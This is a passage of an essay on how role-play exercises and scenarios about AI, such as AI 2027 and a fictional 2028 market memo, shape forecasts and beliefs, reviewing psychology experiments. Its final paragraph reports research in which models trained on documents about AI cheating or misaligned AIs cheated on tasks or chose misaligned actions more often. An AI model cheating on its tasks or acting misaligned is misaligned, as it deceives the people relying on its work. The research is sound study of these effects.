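Green's results apply best to a single decision by a few people who have to deal with each other. Suppose the leading AI company has found a fault in its model, a rival is two months behind, and the government has called both to a meeting. Both companies might pause, or only one, or neither. This situation is fairly similar to the nurses' dispute, so role-players would probably predict the result better than an expert thinking alone.

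Most AI games are harder to get right because they run through many decisions, while the groups in Green's studies stopped after one. If a group has an independent 62% chance of matching reality at each decision, it will get five in a row right only 9% of the time. Green's best results also came from running the same conflict with at least ten groups and taking the most common decision, whereas a typical AI game is run once, with one group.

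Casting does not seem to matter much, at least for human roles. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) recommends choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. But students did well as ministers and executives, and when Green gave some of the steelmaker's roles to "natural leaders" and people good with numbers, those groups did about as well as the rest. Two groups in the nurses' dispute included experienced negotiators and mediators. Neither reached an agreement in an hour and a half, though both correctly guessed what the agreement would have been.

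None of that helps with the player who represents a superintelligence, because nobody is even somewhat similar to one. Some of the most important questions about AI also aren't about anyone's decisions. For example, whether a training method produces an AI with the intended goals is a technical fact, and many groups of students could agree on the wrong answer.

A fair test for the human decisions would be cheap. Researchers could disguise a real dispute between an AI company and a regulator, preferably an ongoing one, and have ten groups act it out while other people forecast the result alone. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours to write the description.

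## How stories about AI change what people believe

Far more people read or watch stories about AI than play games about it, and few of them are trying to forecast anything. Carroll's students knew they were imagining an election for a psychologist, but someone who reads a scenario may come away believing something new without noticing. Psychologists have measured this effect for decades, mostly with stories about crime, illness and student life, and their results are a reasonable starting point for understanding stories about AI.

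### Getting lost in a story

Readers absorbed in a story may have little attention left for arguing with it. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) tested this idea in four experiments. Green and Brock call this absorption "transportation" and measure it with 15 questions, such as whether the reader's mind wandered and how vividly they pictured the characters. (This is the psychologist Melanie Green, not Kesten Green of the role-play studies.)

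In the first three experiments, students read a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed half thought such stabbings were more common than the less absorbed half did. The gap was about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. In the second experiment, readers also went back and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 passages on average, and the others about 10.

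These comparisons don't prove that absorption changed anyone's mind, because people who already fear crime might get more absorbed in a story about a murder. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock therefore tried to control absorption. Students read about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an ice floe, who resist eating each other. Some read it normally, while others looked for words too hard for a ten-year-old, which made them less absorbed. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's values, such as loyalty, the normal readers averaged 4.86, those looking for hard words 4.65, and people who hadn't read the story 4.50.

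The story moved normal readers by about a third of a point, and the distraction removed more than half of that effect. But the readers hunting for words may have taken in less of the plot. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a short memory test, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant after another adjustment based on the thoughts that readers wrote down.

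Telling readers that a story was fiction made almost no difference to what they believed afterwards. Many students in the first three experiments forgot which label they had seen, so Green and Brock had students in the fourth circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading. Nearly all of them then remembered, but the two groups' beliefs still didn't differ. A note at the top of a scenario that it isn't a prediction may therefore have less effect on readers' beliefs than its authors hope.

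### Wrong answers that feel familiar

Stories can mislead people about facts, which is more worrying than making them value loyalty a little more. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people short stories containing both correct and incorrect facts, then a general knowledge test. People used the incorrect facts as answers, and did so more often if they had read the stories twice. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but they also tended to think they had known these "facts" before the experiment, even when hardly anyone gave the same wrong answer without reading the story.

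Knowing the right answer beforehand doesn't seem to protect people from errors in stories. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people repeated errors from stories on questions they had earlier answered correctly, including those they had been most confident about. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warning students that the stories contained errors didn't reduce their reliance on them, even when the stories were easy enough to read that students had plenty of attention left for checking. Having readers press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced this reliance but didn't eliminate it.

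This makes it easier to see how someone could grow up reading Orion's Arm and absorb parts of its future as background knowledge. It is less clear how far the results carry over to beliefs about AI. A reader who learns the wrong capital city from a story can look up the right one, but nobody knows how fast a takeoff would be, so a reader who picks up a belief about that has nothing to check it against.

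### Two weeks later

A story could become more persuasive over time if people forget that a claim came from the story before they forget the claim. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) tested this with 81 people in Germany. Of these, 58 read a 19-page story about a student whose kidnapping turns out to be a hoax, and the other 23 read an unrelated story. Characters in the kidnapping story mention 16 supposed facts in conversation, half of them false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Half of the participants rated their beliefs the same day and half two weeks later.

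On a nine-point scale, the false claims weakened readers' belief in the truth by 0.34 points the same day and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Psychologists call this kind of growth a sleeper effect, and people often cite the experiment as evidence that fiction gets more persuasive over time.

The evidence for growth is weaker than the title suggests. The two figures come from different people, 29 in each group, and each has a standard error of about 0.13. The standard error of the difference between them is

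√(0.13² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.18,

so the increase of 0.27 is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance. The significant result that Appel and Richter report is about the gap between false and true claims, and part of that gap opened because belief in the true ones rose a little. They also expected readers' certainty to return to normal over the two weeks. It moved in that direction, but the change wasn't significant.

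The participants also returned to the same researchers for the study's second session, so some may have guessed what the questions were about, which can greatly affect the results. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* found that a short text seemed to change people's beliefs for as long as a week, but the lasting effect disappeared when the researchers kept participants from connecting the later questions with the text. The text was an argument, not a story, but the same check would be worth making with fiction.

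*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a story with another kind of message, such as a brochure, usually about health. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations straight afterwards and by 0.16 about two months later on average, so the advantage lasted but didn't grow. An advantage of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen story reader would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen brochure reader about 54% of the time. The advantage appeared in people's attitudes and intentions, but not clearly in their factual beliefs.

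This is compatible with Appel and Richter's finding, because they compared a story containing the claims with a story that didn't mention them, and fiction can change beliefs without doing so any better than a leaflet would. But this does suggest that stories have only a modest advantage over nonfiction, and that anyone worried about a persuasive scenario should be nearly as worried about a persuasive essay.

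Some findings about who is most easily persuaded by stories haven't been replicated. In one early study, a story persuaded people less if it was set at their own university, presumably because they read it more critically. According to Appel and Richter, later experiments failed to reproduce this. Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) compared how the same story-based message affected ordinary American adults, state legislators and people recruited online, and found that the effects varied considerably. The average effect on student volunteers is therefore a poor guide to how a scenario will affect a particular senator.

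In Appel and Richter's story, the false facts had nothing to do with the plot, and characters mentioned them where few readers would stop to argue. Readers often pass over the premises of an AI scenario in a similar way. Readers of *AI 2027* argue about whether superintelligence could arrive so soon or would kill everyone, but give much less thought to the premise that one company has a comfortable lead. They may come to believe that a real company has such a lead. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could give some people a version with one leading company and others a version with three, then ask everyone a month later how far apart the real companies are.

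### A story that people know doesn't apply

A newer experiment is closer to reading a scenario while knowing it is invented. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to guess what percentage of analysts' evaluations of each made-up company were positive, and paid them for accurate guesses. Participants saw one analyst's verdict on each company, either alone or with a short story supporting it. For half of the companies, they then learned that the verdict was really about a different company, so they should have ignored it.

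A bare verdict still moved their guesses by about 1 percentage point, and a verdict with a story moved them by 4.2 points. Stories had more influence than bare verdicts even in a version where people knew from the start that the information was irrelevant. People were also more confident in their guesses after an irrelevant story, although those guesses were further from what the evidence justified. About a third of the extra influence appeared among people who said the story hadn't affected them.

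Musolff and colleagues think that a story about a failing company brings other failing companies to mind, and that these stay in mind after the story itself has been ruled out. This is similar to Carroll's explanation of the students' election predictions. It also fits Musolff and colleagues' finding that the extra influence disappeared when they replaced the stories with ones that favoured neither side.

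Four points is a small change, and the participants knew nothing else about these companies. Someone who follows an industry for a living would probably change their view less. But many people know about as little of AI companies' safety work as the participants knew of the invented companies, so frightening or reassuring details in a scenario may affect them more than they would an expert.

### Killer robots

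Autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for a 2018 paper, which they summarise in Good Authority.

The label made no difference to people's opposition. Carpenter had found the same in an earlier survey, although the term did seem to affect media coverage of the campaign. Young and Carpenter also asked everyone which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving an opinion on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The two halves' opinions did not differ significantly, but with about 500 people in each, the survey could easily have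 missed a difference of less than about 6 percentage points.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Among the most devoted viewers, opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. The link with viewing is only a correlation, and may arise because people who distrust machines enjoy films about machines going wrong. The effect of question order is better evidence, since the researchers varied the order themselves. But it appeared in only a small part of the sample, and testing enough subgroups will sometimes produce an effect by chance. When people explained their fears in their own words, they gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

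A whole film may have more effect than a label or a reminder. In an experiment Appel helped run, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards than people who watched a different film. That understanding came from a fictional story, however, so it wasn't necessarily accurate.

The best large study of messages about AI risk is by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who reported in 2025 on three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines about AI as a possible catastrophe, about its present harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, which worried them much more throughout. This answers a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from everything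 else, at least for the few minutes the experiments covered.

None of these experiments tested a long, detailed scenario about AI. The closest evidence comes from the Harvard talk on extinction, after which the audience's estimates rose, and from the letters about climate futures, which made a good outcome seem less likely. It is reasonable to expect a scenario to change some readers' beliefs a little, but the size of the change is unknown, and sometimes so is its direction.

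### The vice president reads *AI 2027*

Experiments measure average effects, but a scenario can also matter because one important person reads it. *AI 2027* had nearly a million visitors in its first few weeks, by its authors' count. In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans might then end up enslaved to AI under Chinese control.

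Vance doesn't seem to have got his view of the race from *AI 2027*. In February 2025, two months before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". So although officials who reason as he does about the race bring about the scenario's worse ending, his reasoning isn't strong evidence that he took the opposite lesson from the one its authors cared about most. In his answer to Douthat he treated a pause as an open question, which may even mean his view had shifted somewhat, but one interview can't settle that.

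Readers can take the race ending as a warning about unsafe AI. But those worried about losing to China will find, in the same text, a stolen model and a rival close enough to make every delay dangerous. A reader who accepts those premises could reasonably ask for tighter security and faster progress.

*AI 2027* states on its front page that it isn't a recommendation and aims at accurate prediction. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks it was urging America to race. But the statement doesn't address how the story will affect readers, and Green and Brock's results are a reason to doubt that such labels have much effect. The section on China's response is also among those that have held up worst, which is unfortunate because the fear of a Chinese race made a pause look impossible to Vance.

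Unlike the earlier scenario, the authors' later *Plan A* gives readers a positive proposal to argue about. But readers now have to remember which of the two similar stories the authors expect and which they want.

### A memo from June 2028

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, released "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. The introduction says that this is a scenario, not a prediction.

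In the memo, AI works so well that companies lay off office workers, who then spend less. As sales fall, companies save money by buying more AI and laying off more people. Output still looks healthy in the official statistics, but the machines producing it don't buy houses or eat in restaurants. AI agents also shop for their owners, which hurts companies that profit from people's habits and impatience. For example, the agents compare every delivery app and avoid the fees that card companies charge.

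On Monday, the S&P 500 fell about 1% and the Dow Jones index about 1.7%. American Express and the delivery company DoorDash, both named in the memo, each fell roughly 7%. Many news reports linked the falls to Citrini.

Most of the overall market's fall could have had other causes. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday, and he had announced new ones over the weekend. Investors had also been selling software shares for weeks because they feared competition from AI. IBM's shares had one of their worst days ever, falling about 13%, but that followed Anthropic's announcement that its AI could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that keeps many customers dependent on IBM.

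The case is stronger for the companies the memo named. Suppose American Express shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, an invented but plausible figure. A 1% fall in the market would then explain 1.2 percentage points of its 7% fall, leaving nearly 6. That remainder includes everything that affected card companies specifically that day, whether or not it came from Citrini. A proper study would compare the companies in the memo with similar ones it left out. The memo and the tariff news both arrived while the market was closed, so the timing doesn't help much in separating their effects.

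Even if the memo caused the whole remainder, this wouldn't show that investors believed the crisis would happen. Some may have sold because they expected others to sell. Others may have considered for the first time what a tireless AI shopper would do to card fees. That was a good reason to lower their valuations, even if they thought 10% unemployment by 2028 was absurd. Musolff's participants had no such reason to change their beliefs, because the experimenters had told them that the story was about another company.

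The memo is also a chain of steps, each of which sounds likely given the one before. Its gloomiest conclusions depend on governments and central banks doing too little for two years, which the writers assumed because they needed the spiral to continue. A reader who remembers only the spiral has forgotten that it depends on this assumption.

### Whether a scenario can bring about what it describes

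Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. A government that keeps reading that its rival will never slow down has a reason to speed up, which then gives the rival a reason to do the same. Defenders of scenarios reply that people have to picture a disaster before they will act to prevent it.

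A small invented model helps show when each side is right. Two governments must each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 10 points. A government that holds back alone gets 0, and one that races gets 6 whatever the other does. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back earns it 10q points on average, so it should hold back only if q is above 60%.

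Suppose its leaders start at 65% and a vivid scenario lowers this to 55%. They now race, although nothing about the rival has changed. If they had started at 20% or 90%, the same ten-point drop would not have changed their decision. A story with a small average effect could therefore matter a great deal when leaders are close to undecided, and hardly at all otherwise.

But a scenario in which the race ends in catastrophe should make racing look worse. If the leaders value racing at 4 instead of 6, they need to be only 40% confident that their rival will hold back, so at 55% they hold back after all. *AI 2027* pushes readers in both directions, since it describes a rival who won't stop and a race that kills everyone. Which effect is larger depends on which part readers believe. Vance's answer to Douthat was mostly about the rival.

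The best-known case of a story prompting preventive action also involves a computer. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether something like that could really happen. The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed the first presidential directive on computer security.

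*WarGames* led Reagan to ask whether anyone could break into military computers. The film wasn't evidence that they could, but officials could find out by examining the computers. The belief that China will never agree to a pause is harder to check, because the only real test is to propose one, and a government that is already sure China would refuse won't do that. This is a reason to worry more about scenarios that make a rival's behaviour seem inevitable than about those that describe a technical failure. However, *WarGames* may not be typical, because people remember it for the action it led to, and nobody has counted the alarming films that presidents watched and forgot.

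*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It didn't reduce their trust in politics, although many people had assumed it would. Saying that violence can be justified is very different from committing it, but writers who hope a frightening story will lead to careful regulation can't control whether people respond this way instead.

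AI systems learn from stories too, because companies train them on huge amounts of public text. Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model became more likely to cheat on its tasks after training on invented documents that merely discussed AI models cheating. Further training of the kind companies give their products removed the most serious misbehaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AIs made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved ones cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but didn't remove them. The researchers added far more text than any single scenario contains, so *AI 2027* alone is unlikely to make a model misaligned.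 The improvement from documents about well-behaved AIs also suggests that companies can add many such examples instead of asking people to stop writing about dangerous AI.
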